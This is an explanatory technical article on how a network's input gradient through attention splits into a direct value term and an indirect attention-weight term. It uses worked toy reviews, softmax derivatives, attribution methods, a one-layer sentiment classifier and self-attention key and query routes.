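# Splitting a Network's Input Gradient into Direct and Indirect Parts Through Attention

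## What the split separates and the notation it needs

Many neural networks combine their inputs, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, by taking a weighted average. Attention computes the weights, and it is central to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The network learns the rule for computing the weights during training, but it computes new weights each time from the same inputs it then averages. An input can therefore change the output both through its own weighted value and by changing how much weight each input receives.

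Researchers often measure an input's influence by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. In a network with attention, this derivative separates exactly into a direct term, for the change in the value being weighted, and an indirect term, for the change in the attention weights. Some methods for explaining predictions keep both terms and others drop the indirect one, and researchers call either result the "gradient".

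### A review scored by weighted words

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, study one of the smallest models that behave this way. It classifies IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews as positive or negative. Each token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, has an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted in training. From this embedding the model computes both the token's value, which raises or lowers the output, and its attention score, which determines how heavily the value counts. The output is the weighted average of the values. After training, a token's value tracked how much more often it appeared in positive reviews than in negative ones, and its score tracked the size of that difference regardless of sign. A word with strong positive or negative sentiment thus has both an extreme value and a heavy weight,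 and changing its embedding generally changes both.

A toy version fits on paper. Let a single number stand for each word, and let a review consist of "brilliant" (2), "slow" (−1) and "watchable" (1). The number is the word's value, and its size without the sign is the word's attention score, so the scores are 2, 1 and 1. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that sum to one: it raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total,

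$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}.$$

The attention weights are 0.576 for "brilliant" and 0.212 for each of the other two. The output is 0.576 × 2 − 0.212 × 1 + 0.212 × 1 = 1.152, a positive prediction.

If "slow" became slightly harsher, going from −1 to −1.1, and the weights stayed the same, the output would fall by 0.021. But the change also raises the word's score, so its weight rises to 0.229. Because the weights must sum to one, the weight on "brilliant" falls to 0.564 and the weight on "watchable" to 0.207. The recomputed output is 1.082, a fall of 0.070, and about 70 percent of that fall comes from the shift in weights.

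### Features, weights and derivatives

A feature is one input whose influence an analyst wants to measure. In the toy it is a word; in other models it may be a table column, a token's vector, an image patch or a direction in the network's internal activity. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th feature, $x$ for all $n$ of them together, $s_i(x)$ for the attention score of feature $i$ and $a_i(x)$ for its attention weight. The whole forward computation is then

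$$y = f\big(a_1(x)\,x_1,\; \dots,\; a_n(x)\,x_n\big),$$

where $y$ is the output and $f$ stands for everything that happens after the multiplication. In the toy, $f$ just adds. In the model of Wu and colleagues it adds the weighted embeddings and reads a single number off the sum. In a larger network $f$ may contain many further layers. The notation $a_i(x)$, with the whole of $x$ in the brackets, matters: every score appears in the softmax denominator, so each weight depends on all the features.

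Transformers compute the scores in a more complicated way. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes the method for a one-layer sentiment classifier. The classifier multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. A token's attention score is the dot product of its key with a query, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. The classifier then uses softmax to turn the scores into weights and takes the weighted average of the values. It uses only the query of a special token that stands for the verdict, whereas a full transformer uses every token's query and computes a weighted average for each. The formula for $y$ still applies because the matrix that produces the values is constant and can be treated as part of $f$.

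The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is a slope that measures how fast $y$ changes as $x$ changes. With several features, there is one slope for each, the partial derivative $\partial y/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast $y$ changes when $x_i$ changes and the other features are held fixed. The gradient is the collection of these slopes. If a feature is itself a vector, its gradient is a vector with one slope per coordinate. The attention weights, including those on the other features, also depend on $x_i$. The total gradient is the ordinary derivative, which includes the effect on $y$ of changes in all these weights.

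When a quantity affects the output through several intermediate steps, the chain rule multiplies the slopes along each route and adds the results. In the formula for $y$, the feature $x_i$ appears once as a factor in $a_i(x)\,x_i$ and also inside all the weights. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) describes an attention layer in nearly the same way, with an output that depends on the tokens explicitly and also through a gating term, the paper's name for the attention weight. The direct term is the slope with respect to $x_i$ when all attention weights are held fixed. The indirect term is the rest of the gradient, made up of the own-weight change, by which a feature alters its own weight, and the cross-weight change, by which it alters the weights of the others.

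The total gradient for "slow" is 0.668, of which 0.212 comes from the direct term, 0.167 from the own-weight change and 0.289 from the cross-weight change. Multiplying 0.668 by the change of −0.1 predicts a fall of 0.067, while recomputing gave a fall of 0.070. The two differ because a derivative is exact only for vanishingly small changes.

### Sensitivity and contribution

An analyst who asks how much a word matters may be asking about sensitivity, which is how the output would change if the word changed, or about contribution, which is how much of the current output came from the word. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) defines contribution as a list of numbers, one per feature, that add up to the output.

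Sensitivity and contribution can rank the same inputs in opposite order. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ with both inputs at zero. The slope is 1 with respect to $X_1$ and 0 with respect to $X_2$, so the output is sensitive only to $X_1$. But the output is $0 + 1$, and all of it comes from $X_2$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) has an example with one input, where the function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the slope is zero, although moving the input there from zero raised the output to 1. Sensitivity is also measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is measured in units of output.

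Measuring sensitivity in the ordinary sense requires the total gradient, because the attention weights change with the input in the running model. The direct term measures a narrower kind of sensitivity: how the prediction changes when a word moves slightly and its weight stays as computed. Jain and Wallace (2019) deliberately used this narrower measure in *Attention is not Explanation* to test whether attention weights agree with gradient-based measures of importance. They isolated it by blocking the gradient at the attention module. On IMDB reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients (1 means identical order, 0 no relation) averaged 0.37 in a model that first mixes the words through a recurrent network, and about 0.65 in one that processes each word separately. Part of the higher figure follows from the algebra, because a word's direct term has the word's own attention weight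 as a factor when nothing mixes the words beforehand. In the toy review, the direct term equals the weight.

The direct term is most useful for measuring how much each word contributes to the output. The toy output is a sum of three weighted values, 1.152, −0.212 and 0.212, which are natural candidates for the three words' shares. Multiplying the direct term for "slow", 0.212, by the word's value, −1, gives exactly its share. Attention weights alone would miss the sign, since "slow" and "watchable" have equal weights but push the output in opposite directions. Lopardo and colleagues found the same problem on a real review, where all seven methods they tried marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only two showed that it counted against a positive verdict.

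The Gradient × Input attribution score is the gradient with respect to a feature multiplied by the feature's value, or the dot product of the two if the feature is a vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the multiplication as a way to convert a sensitivity into an estimate of importance.

Conservation means that the attribution scores of all features sum to the output. Ali and colleagues treat it as a main axiom for attribution because it divides the whole prediction among the features.

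Frozen attention means treating the attention weights as constants when taking the derivative. In code, a programmer detaches the weights, or applies a stop-gradient, which changes the derivative but not the output.

The toy review illustrates how the three interact. The last column shows how much the output falls when we delete the word and recompute the weights.

| Word | Value | Attention weight | Gradient × Input, total gradient | Gradient × Input, frozen attention | Fall in output on deletion |
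|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 2 | 0.576 | 2.129 | 1.152 | 1.152 |
| slow | −1 | 0.212 | −0.668 | −0.212 | −0.579 |
| watchable | 1 | 0.212 | 0.180 | 0.212 | −0.041 |
| Sum | | | 1.641 | 1.152 | 0.532 |

With frozen attention, the scores sum to the output of 1.152, so conservation holds. With the total gradient, their sum exceeds the output by more than 40 percent. *Privileged Attribution Constrained Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) offers the intuition that Gradient × Input corresponds to a feature's total contribution to the output. This overstates what Gradient × Input measures in a model with attention unless the attention weights are frozen, and even then the exact sum depends on $f$ being as simple as it is here.

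The deletion column shows that a feature's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. "Watchable" has a positive share, yet deleting it would raise the score slightly, because most of its weight would pass to "brilliant". *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves more generally that the scores from a set of common attribution methods match the effect of removing feature groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. Recomputed attention is not linear. Contributions under frozen attention divide up the result with the attention weights held fixed, so they leave out each feature's part in setting those weights.

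### Three meanings of "direct"

Papers that separate the two routes use different names for them. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which traces a model's text back to regions of an image, calls the direct term the value-path contribution. It presents this term as a heuristic approximation because the exact gradient has further terms that run through the keys and queries. Other papers use "direct" to mean something else.

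One such use concerns the layers of a transformer. Each attention head (a unit that computes its own weights and its own average) and each feed-forward block (a unit that transforms one position at a time) adds its output to a running sum, and the last step of the model converts that sum into logits, the raw scores of the possible next tokens. Ferrando and colleagues describe direct logit attribution, which applies this last step to one component's output alone to measure what it adds to a token's logit without help from later layers. "Direct" here means bypassing the later layers, whereas the direct term of the gradient follows values through every layer and holds only the attention weights fixed. For example, the embedding of a word early in a prompt can reach the final position, where the model makes its prediction, only through attention heads, so its direct logit attribution is zero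 even though its direct term may be large.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses "direct contribution" in an intermediate sense. The term covers a single layer, like a direct effect that skips later layers, but it also treats the attention weights computed in that layer as constant, as frozen attention does.

In causal analysis, a direct effect is the part of an effect that does not pass through a mediator, an intermediate quantity the analyst chooses. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with a one-layer transformer in which an attention head influences the logits both directly and through the feed-forward block. Replacing the head's output with its output on a different input, one path at a time, gives a separate estimate of the effect through each path. With the feed-forward block as mediator, the head's direct effect again skips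 later computation. With the attention weights as mediator, the causal direct effect follows the same route as the direct term, but it measures the effect of an actual change to the input. When "slow" moved from −1 to −1.1, the causal direct effect was the 0.021 fall in the output with the weights held at their old values. The direct term times −0.1 gives the same figure, because the toy output is a plain sum once the weights are fixed. The two numbers can differ if $f$ curves, as it does in any deep network.

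## Deriving the direct and indirect terms

The total gradient for "slow" in the toy review had three parts: 0.212, 0.167 and 0.289. They come from the product rule, which gives the derivative of a product when both factors vary. In a model with attention, each feature enters the output as its attention weight times its value.

### The product rule

Let $z_i = a_i(x)\,x_i$ be the weighted value of feature $i$, so that the output is $y = f(z_1, \dots, z_n)$. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of $f$ with respect to $z_i$, with the other weighted values held fixed. If $f$ only sums its inputs, every $g_i$ equals 1. In a larger network, $g_i$ depends on all the later layers.

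Now change one feature, $x_j$. The change can reach the output through every weighted value, and the chain rule adds up these effects:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i g_i\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

Each $z_i$ is a product, so its derivative has two pieces:

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} = a_i\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial x_j} + x_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

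The features are separate inputs, so $\partial x_i/\partial x_j$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The first piece therefore survives only for feature $j$ itself. The second piece can survive for every feature, because changing $x_j$ can change every weight. Substituting gives the general formula:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = \underbrace{g_j\,a_j}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_i g_i\,x_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j}}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

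Freezing the attention weights sets every $\partial a_i/\partial x_j$ to zero, which removes the sum and leaves $g_j a_j$. The factor $g_i x_i$ in the indirect term is the derivative of the output with respect to the weight $a_i$, so each summand multiplies the output's sensitivity to a weight by that weight's sensitivity to $x_j$. If the features are vectors, $g_i x_i$ becomes a dot product and $\partial a_i/\partial x_j$ becomes a vector with one entry per coordinate.

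The formula is exact. When a weight and a value both change by a finite amount, the change in their product includes the product of the two changes, but this term shrinks faster than either change and so drops out of the derivative. The direct term still depends on attention because it contains the current weight $a_j$, and $g_j$ may also depend on the other weights if $f$ is nonlinear.

Several papers derive the same two terms under other names. Hankemeier and Schilling (2026), who study attention over time steps in traffic forecasting, call them the value path and the weight path in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*. Do and Thai (2026) call them value transport and gating in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, and *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) calls them source and routing variations. Dropping the indirect term can narrow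 a theoretical result as well as an explanation. Hankemeier and Schilling point out that an earlier analysis of how language models lose information from most of their input assumed attention weights that do not depend on the input. That analysis therefore covered the direct term and the residual connection, which copies a layer's input to its output, but left out the effects of keys and queries.

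### Where the own-weight change goes

Taking the case $i = j$ out of the sum gives the three-part version:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = \underbrace{g_j\,a_j}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{g_j\,x_j\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_j}}_{\text{own-weight change}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq j} g_i\,x_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j}}_{\text{cross-weight change}}.$$

There are two reasonable ways to group these terms into two parts. The first adds the own-weight change to the direct term, because together they make up the derivative of the feature's own weighted value $z_j$. For "slow", this gives 0.379 through the word's own weighted value and 0.289 through the other words. The second adds the own-weight change to the cross-weight change, which gives 0.212 with the weights fixed and 0.456 from changes in the weights. Both pairs add up to 0.668, but the "direct" share is 57 percent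 in the first and 32 percent in the second, so a reported share is hard to interpret without knowing which grouping produced it.

This report uses the second grouping throughout, which matches what frozen attention computes. Detaching the attention weights removes a feature's effect on its own weight as well as its effect on the other weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution methods, two of which work this way.

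There is also a mathematical reason. Softmax weights always sum to one, so their changes sum to zero. Suppose $f$ adds, and we raise the value of every word in the toy review by 10 while leaving the scores alone. The output rises by 10, and the total gradient for "slow" stays at 0.668. The indirect term also stays at 0.456, because the extra 10 multiplies weight changes that sum to zero. But the own-weight change moves from 0.167 to −1.503 and the cross-weight change from 0.289 to 1.959. The division between these two pieces therefore depends on the choice of zero point for the values, and a large own-weight change may reflect only that choice.

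The three-part version is more informative when the weights do not have to sum to one. For example, if each weight depends only on its own feature, the cross-weight change is zero and the indirect term is entirely own-weight change.

### The derivative of softmax

So far the weights could come from any smooth rule, but to calculate the indirect term we need a specific one. Most attention uses softmax, which gives the weights $a_i = e^{s_i}/Z$, where $Z = e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}$. The derivative of $Z$ with respect to the score $s_j$ is $e^{s_j}$.

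For the weight that belongs to the raised score, numerator and denominator both change. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = \frac{e^{s_j} Z - e^{s_j} e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = a_j - a_j^2 = a_j(1 - a_j).$$

For any other weight, only the denominator changes:

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{e^{s_i} e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = -a_i\,a_j \qquad (i \neq j).$$

Using $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ for a number that is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, we can write both cases as

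$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - a_j\big).$$

When a score rises, its own weight grows and every other weight shrinks in proportion to its size. Take three features with weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. As the third score rises, the third weight grows at a rate of 0.082 per unit of score. The first weight shrinks at a rate of 0.060 and the second at 0.022, and these two decreases add up to the third weight's increase.

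The factor $a_j(1 - a_j)$ is largest at a weight of one half, where it equals 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) treats this as a training problem, because extreme scores put softmax in a flat region where gradients vanish. When nearly all the weight is on one feature, small changes in the scores also barely change the weights, so the total gradient is usually close to the direct term. The indirect term can still be large if the scores respond very steeply to the input or the values are very far apart.

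A feature may also affect several scores at once. In that case Do and Thai obtain

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j} = a_i\left(\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_k a_k\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

A weight grows only if its score rises faster than the weighted average of all the scores. If a change in the input raises every score equally, no weight changes.

### From scores to the output

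Suppose that the output is a plain weighted average, $y = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the value of feature $i$. To find the effect of one score, hold the values fixed and insert the softmax derivative:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = \sum_i v_i\,a_i\big(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - a_j\big) = a_j v_j - a_j \sum_i a_i v_i = a_j\,(v_j - y).$$

Raising a feature's score raises the output only if the feature's value exceeds the current average. A positive value is not enough, because the extra weight comes from the other features. In the toy review, "watchable" has a value of 1 and the output is 1.152, so more attention to this mildly positive word would lower the output.

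For a more general $f$, the same calculation works if $v_i$ is replaced by $b_i = g_i v_i$, the derivative of the output with respect to weight $a_i$. The score derivative is then $a_j(b_j - \bar b)$, where $\bar b = \sum_i a_i b_i$ is the weighted average. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive this expression for the training loss, a measure of error. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so scores rise for tokens whose $b$ is below average and fall for those above it. Agarwal and colleagues call $\bar b - b_j$ an advantage, a reinforcement-learning term for how much better an action is than the average action. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that the score gradient has exactly the form of a standard reinforcement-learning update with the average reward subtracted.

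Because the score derivative compares a feature's value with the average, it can also be tiny for a feature on which the output depends heavily. Suppose three features have scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 3, 3 and 0. The first two share almost all the weight, and the output is 2.973. The output's derivative is 3 with respect to the first weight but only 0.013 with respect to the first score, because any weight the first feature gains comes almost entirely from the second, which has the same value. Deleting the first feature lowers the output only to 2.946, while deleting both lowers it to 0. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves the general version of this result and calls the cause attention self-repair. A near-zero indirect term can therefore come from a feature with a close substitute, so it is not evidence that attention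 to the feature is unimportant.

The score derivatives always sum to zero:

$$\sum_j a_j(v_j - y) = \sum_j a_j v_j - y \sum_j a_j = y - y = 0.$$

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of every softmax weight by the same factor, so the weights and the output don't change. The score derivatives therefore sum to zero. In the toy review, they are 0.488, −0.456 and −0.032.

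The indirect terms of the features need not sum to zero, because each also depends on how the scores respond to the feature. Adding up the routes through all the scores gives

$$\text{indirect term for } x_j = \sum_i a_i\,(v_i - y)\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

In the toy review, a word's score is its absolute value. Raising "slow" from −1 towards zero therefore lowers its score, so its score derivative of −0.456 becomes an indirect term of +0.456. The three indirect terms sum to 0.912.

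Do and Thai write this sum in a form that also subtracts the average from the score slopes:

$$\sum_i a_i\,(v_i - y)\left(\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_k a_k\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

Subtracting the average does not change the indirect term, because the factors $a_i(v_i - y)$ sum to zero. The result is a weighted covariance between the values and the responses of the scores, which measures whether the two tend to be high together. The indirect term is positive if raising $x_j$ tends to shift attention towards high values and negative if it tends to shift attention towards low ones. It is zero when all the attended values are equal, however much the weights change.

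### Three features worked in full

Let $x = (2, 1, 0)$, and let each number serve as both the feature's score and its value. The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing by this total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The output is

$$y = 0.665 \times 2 + 0.245 \times 1 + 0.090 \times 0 = 1.575.$$

The function $f$ only adds, so every $g_i$ is 1 and each direct term equals the attention weight. Each feature affects only its own score, with a slope of 1, so the indirect term is $a_j(x_j - y)$. For the first feature this is 0.665 × (2 − 1.575) = 0.283, which makes the total gradient 0.948.

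The three-part version gives the same result in more steps. As the first feature rises, its own weight grows at the rate 0.665 × 0.335 = 0.223. This weight multiplies a value of 2, so the own-weight change is 0.445. The second weight shrinks at the rate 0.665 × 0.245 = 0.163 and multiplies a value of 1. The third weight also shrinks, but it multiplies a value of 0 and has no effect. The cross-weight change is therefore −0.163, and the two changes add up to 0.283 when computed from unrounded values.

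| Feature | Direct term | Own-weight change | Cross-weight change | Indirect term | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 2$ | 0.665 | 0.445 | −0.163 | 0.283 | 0.948 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 0.245 | 0.185 | −0.326 | −0.141 | 0.104 |
| $x_3 = 0$ | 0.090 | 0 | −0.142 | −0.142 | −0.052 |
| Sum | 1.000 | 0.630 | −0.630 | 0 | 1.000 |

The bottom row serves as a check. If all three features rise by the same small amount, all the scores rise equally and the weights stay the same, so the output must rise by that amount too. The total gradients must therefore sum to 1 and the indirect terms to 0. In Gradient × Input scores, the indirect terms need not cancel, because each is multiplied by a different value.

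The first feature is the only one with a value above the average of 1.575 and the only one with a positive indirect term. For the second feature, shifts in the weights offset more than half of the direct effect.

For the third feature, the indirect term is larger than the direct term and has the opposite sign. With the attention weights fixed, raising $x_3$ raises the output at the rate 0.090. With the weights free to change, raising $x_3$ also shifts attention from the other two features to the third. The weight that the third feature gains adds nothing to the output because the feature's value is 0. The first feature loses weight at the rate 0.060, which lowers the output at the rate 0.120 because its value is 2. The second loses weight at the rate 0.022, which lowers the output at the same rate because its value is 1. The combined loss of 0.142 outweighs the direct gain of 0.090, so the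 total gradient is −0.052. Raising $x_3$ from 0 to 0.1 and recomputing everything lowers the output from 1.575 to 1.570, so an analyst who used frozen attention would get the wrong sign for the running model's response.

The total gradient in this example simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = a_j\,(1 + x_j - y),$$

so the sign changes whenever a feature's value is more than 1 below the average. The threshold is 1 because the score and the value both rise one for one with the feature. If the score rose twice as fast, the gap would only need to exceed 0.5. As $x_3$ grows, it catches up with the threshold. The output keeps falling until $x_3$ reaches about 0.56, and from there it rises.

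The output of an attention layer is usually a vector, which has no single sign to reverse. Do and Thai study a related reversal in its length. They take a small change $u$ to a token's vector and ask whether the resulting change in the output is longer or shorter than $u$. Let $D$ be the response with the weights fixed and $I$ the additional response from the changing weights. The squared length of the full response is

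$$\|D + I\|^2 = \|D\|^2 + 2\,D \cdot I + \|I\|^2.$$

If $D$ is shorter than $u$ but $D + I$ is longer, a change that would shrink under fixed attention weights grows in the running model. This happens when $2D \cdot I + \|I\|^2$ exceeds $\|u\|^2 - \|D\|^2$, the squared length that $u$ loses under fixed weights. The indirect response can cause this growth without opposing the direct one. For example, if $u$ has length 1, $D$ is (0.5, 0) and $I$ is (0, 1), then $D$ and $I$ are at right angles, and adding $I$ increases the length of the response from 0.5 to about 1.118. Do and Thai compared their predictions with the measured effects of small perturbations in four transformer architectures and report that they agreed.

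### The gradient of a one-layer classifier

Lopardo and colleagues carry out the same derivation for their sentiment classifier, with trained matrices in place of the toy's single numbers. The classifier has $K$ attention heads. Each head multiplies its average of the value vectors by a trained row of coefficients $W_\ell$ to get a number. The output $y$ is the mean of these numbers, and a positive output means a positive review.

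The feature is the embedding $e_t$ of the token at position $t$, which includes information about the position. Within a head, the token's key is $W_k e_t$ and its value is $v_t = W_v e_t$. The query $q$ comes from the special token that stands for the verdict, and $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key. Theorem 4.1 of the paper, with the head labels left off the symbols inside the brackets, is

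$$\nabla_{e_t} y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{heads}}\left[\,a_t\,W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{a_t}{\sqrt{d}}\;W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s a_s v_s\Big)\,W_k^\top q\,\right].$$

The symbol $\nabla_{e_t}$ denotes the gradient with respect to the embedding, and $\top$ turns a matrix's rows into columns.

The first summand is the direct term. With the attention weights fixed, the token adds $a_t W_\ell W_v e_t$ to the head's output, and the gradient of that expression with respect to $e_t$ is $a_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top$.

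The second summand is the indirect term, which factors into pieces already derived. $W_\ell v_t$ corresponds to the token's value $v_j in the toy example, and $W_\ell \sum_s a_s v_s$ corresponds to the head's output $y$. Their difference times $a_t$ is therefore the score derivative $a_j(v_j - y)$. The remaining factor, $W_k^\top q/\sqrt{d}$, is the gradient of the token's score with respect to its embedding, since the score is $q^\top W_k e_t/\sqrt{d}$.

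The proof in the paper's appendix uses the three-part version as an intermediate step. Differentiating the weighted average gives an own-weight change, a direct term and a cross-weight change, and the proof then merges the first and third. The first expression for the gradient of $a_t$ contains a misprint, since it subtracts a weighted average of identical terms and so equals zero. The later line, with the factor $a_t - a_t^2$, has the correct softmax derivative.

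Within one head, the gradients of different tokens differ only in the multipliers of two shared vectors. Every token's direct term is a multiple of $W_v^\top W_\ell^\top$, and its indirect term is a multiple of $W_k^\top q$. The direct term's multiplier is the attention weight, which is never negative. The indirect term's multiplier is positive for tokens whose values push the head's output above its current level and negative for tokens whose values pull it down.

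Lopardo and colleagues highlight the case where a token's value vector is close to the head's average, so the indirect term vanishes and only the direct term remains. More generally, the indirect term vanishes whenever $W_\ell$ maps the two vectors to the same number, even if they are not close. The direct term still carries a sign, unlike the attention weight, because the coordinates of $W_v^\top W_\ell^\top$ can be negative.

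They also suggest that the factor $a_t$ explains part of the correlation between attention weights and gradients. Both terms include this factor, but the indirect term also contains the average $\sum_s a_s v_s$, which depends on all the weights. The correlation should therefore be weaker where the indirect term is large. Lopardo and colleagues caution that it may not hold in deeper models.

The average also includes padding. The classifier always computes attention over 256 positions and fills the empty ones in a short review with a padding token. These positions have attention weights and values too, so whether extra attention to a word raises the output can depend partly on the values at padded positions.

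The theorem treats the query as fixed, which is correct for ordinary words because, in a single layer, the special token's query depends only on that token's own embedding. Changing the special token's embedding would change the query and therefore every score. The theorem has no term for this effect, but Do and Thai include it in their derivation.

With a second layer, the query is no longer fixed even when an ordinary word changes, because the special token's vector by then contains information averaged from the whole review. Changing a word also changes the keys and values at other positions, because those positions attended to it in the first layer. The factor $W_k^\top q/\sqrt{d}$ therefore no longer covers all the ways a word can change the scores.

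The classifier also omits two standard parts of a transformer, residual connections and non-linear feed-forward blocks. Lopardo and colleagues expect residual connections to be easy to add because they are linear. Non-linear blocks are harder because the slopes $g_i$ would then vary with the input instead of being fixed by $W_\ell$. The paper includes an experiment on a classifier with six layers and six heads, but that experiment does not test the gradient formula. It compares attention weights with LIME, a method that explains a prediction by deleting words and fitting a simple model to the resulting predictions.

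## Self-attention: the effects of values, keys and queries

The classifier of Lopardo and colleagues uses a single query, which an ordinary word cannot change. In a full transformer, every token has its own query, so changing a token can also change where that token attends. A token can therefore affect the output through its value, key or query.

### One attention head

Self-attention takes its queries, keys and values from the same sequence of tokens. Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, explains the design by building it up from simpler versions. A head that only computed values would process each token in isolation, so the head takes a weighted average of the values across tokens. The weights could come from dot products between the tokens' own vectors, but then the head could not learn them. Passing every token through one trained matrix first would make the weights learnable,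 but token A would still score exactly as high for token B as B does for A. Using separate matrices for queries and keys removes this symmetry.

The feature is again a token's vector, $x_i$, with query $W_Q x_i$, key $W_K x_i$ and value $W_V x_i$. The attention score of token $i$ for the query of token $t$ is

$$s_{ti} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_i)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

with $d$ as before. The attention weights $p_{ti}$ need two indices because each query has its own set. The output at token $t$ is

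$$y_t = \sum_i p_{ti}\,W_V x_i.$$

Since $y_t$ and $x_j$ are both vectors, the derivative of $y_t$ with respect to $x_j$ is a matrix, called the Jacobian. Multiplying it by a small change $\varepsilon$ in $x_j$ gives the resulting change in $y_t$.

### The three routes

Suppose first that the change $\varepsilon$ reaches only the token's value. The value changes by $W_V\varepsilon$, and the head multiplies this by the attention weight, so the derivative along this route is

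$$\text{value:}\quad p_{tj}\,W_V.$$

This is the direct term, and it is all that remains under frozen attention.

Now let the change reach only the key. It alters a single score for the query of token $t$, namely $s_{tj}$, by $(W_K\varepsilon)\cdot(W_Q x_t)/\sqrt{d}$. By the softmax derivative, raising that score moves the output at the rate $p_{tj}W_V(x_j - \bar x_t)$, where $\bar x_t = \sum_i p_{ti}x_i$ is the attention-weighted mean token. Multiplying the two rates gives

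$$\text{key:}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,p_{tj}\,W_V(x_j - \bar x_t)\,(W_K^\top W_Q x_t)^\top.$$

This matrix is a column vector times a row vector. The row measures how much a change to the token raises its score, and the column is the direction in which the output moves when the score rises. A change to the token's key can therefore move the output only along one line, towards the token's value or away from it.

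The query matters only if the changed token is also the one whose output is under study, so that $j = t$. A change in the query alters all the scores at once, each by $x_i^\top W_K^\top W_Q\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. Adding up the effects on the output gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i p_{ti}\,W_V(x_i - \bar x_t)\,x_i^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,\varepsilon.$$

The weighted deviations $p_{ti}(x_i - \bar x_t)$ sum to zero, so replacing $x_i^\top$ by $(x_i - \bar x_t)^\top$ changes nothing. The derivative is then

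$$\text{query:}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,W_V\,\mathrm{Cov}_t(x)\,W_K^\top W_Q, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}_t(x) = \sum_i p_{ti}\,(x_i - \bar x_t)(x_i - \bar x_t)^\top.$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_t(x)$ is the covariance matrix of the tokens, weighted by attention. It measures how much the tokens spread around their weighted mean in each direction. The product $W_V\,\mathrm{Cov}_t(x)\,W_K^\top$ is the covariance between the tokens' values and their keys. Changing the query shifts weight towards tokens with certain keys, and the output changes only if those tokens tend to have different values from the rest.

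The full derivative is the sum of all three matrices for a token that is also the query, and the sum of the first two for any other token. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) gives the same three terms for a whole sequence, and *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) identifies the covariance matrix in the query term.

The key and query routes together make up the indirect term. This split differs from the one into own-weight and cross-weight changes, because changing a token's key or query generally changes both its own weight and the weights of the other tokens.

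The earlier example with features 2, 1 and 0 fits this scheme if each token is a single number and all three matrices equal 1. The second token is 1, so its query gives the same scores of 2, 1 and 0, and therefore the same weights and output of 1.575.

| Token | Value route | Key route | Query route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.283 | 0 | 0.948 |
| 1 (also the query) | 0.245 | −0.141 | 0.424 | 0.528 |
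| 0 | 0.090 | −0.142 | 0 | −0.052 |

The value and key columns repeat the direct and indirect terms from before. The query route adds 0.424, the variance of the three numbers under the attention weights, and raises the second token's derivative from 0.104 to 0.528. Most of that token's influence on its own output now comes from changing the attention weights. Raising the token from 1 to 1.1 and recomputing the output increases it by 0.050, close to the predicted 0.053.

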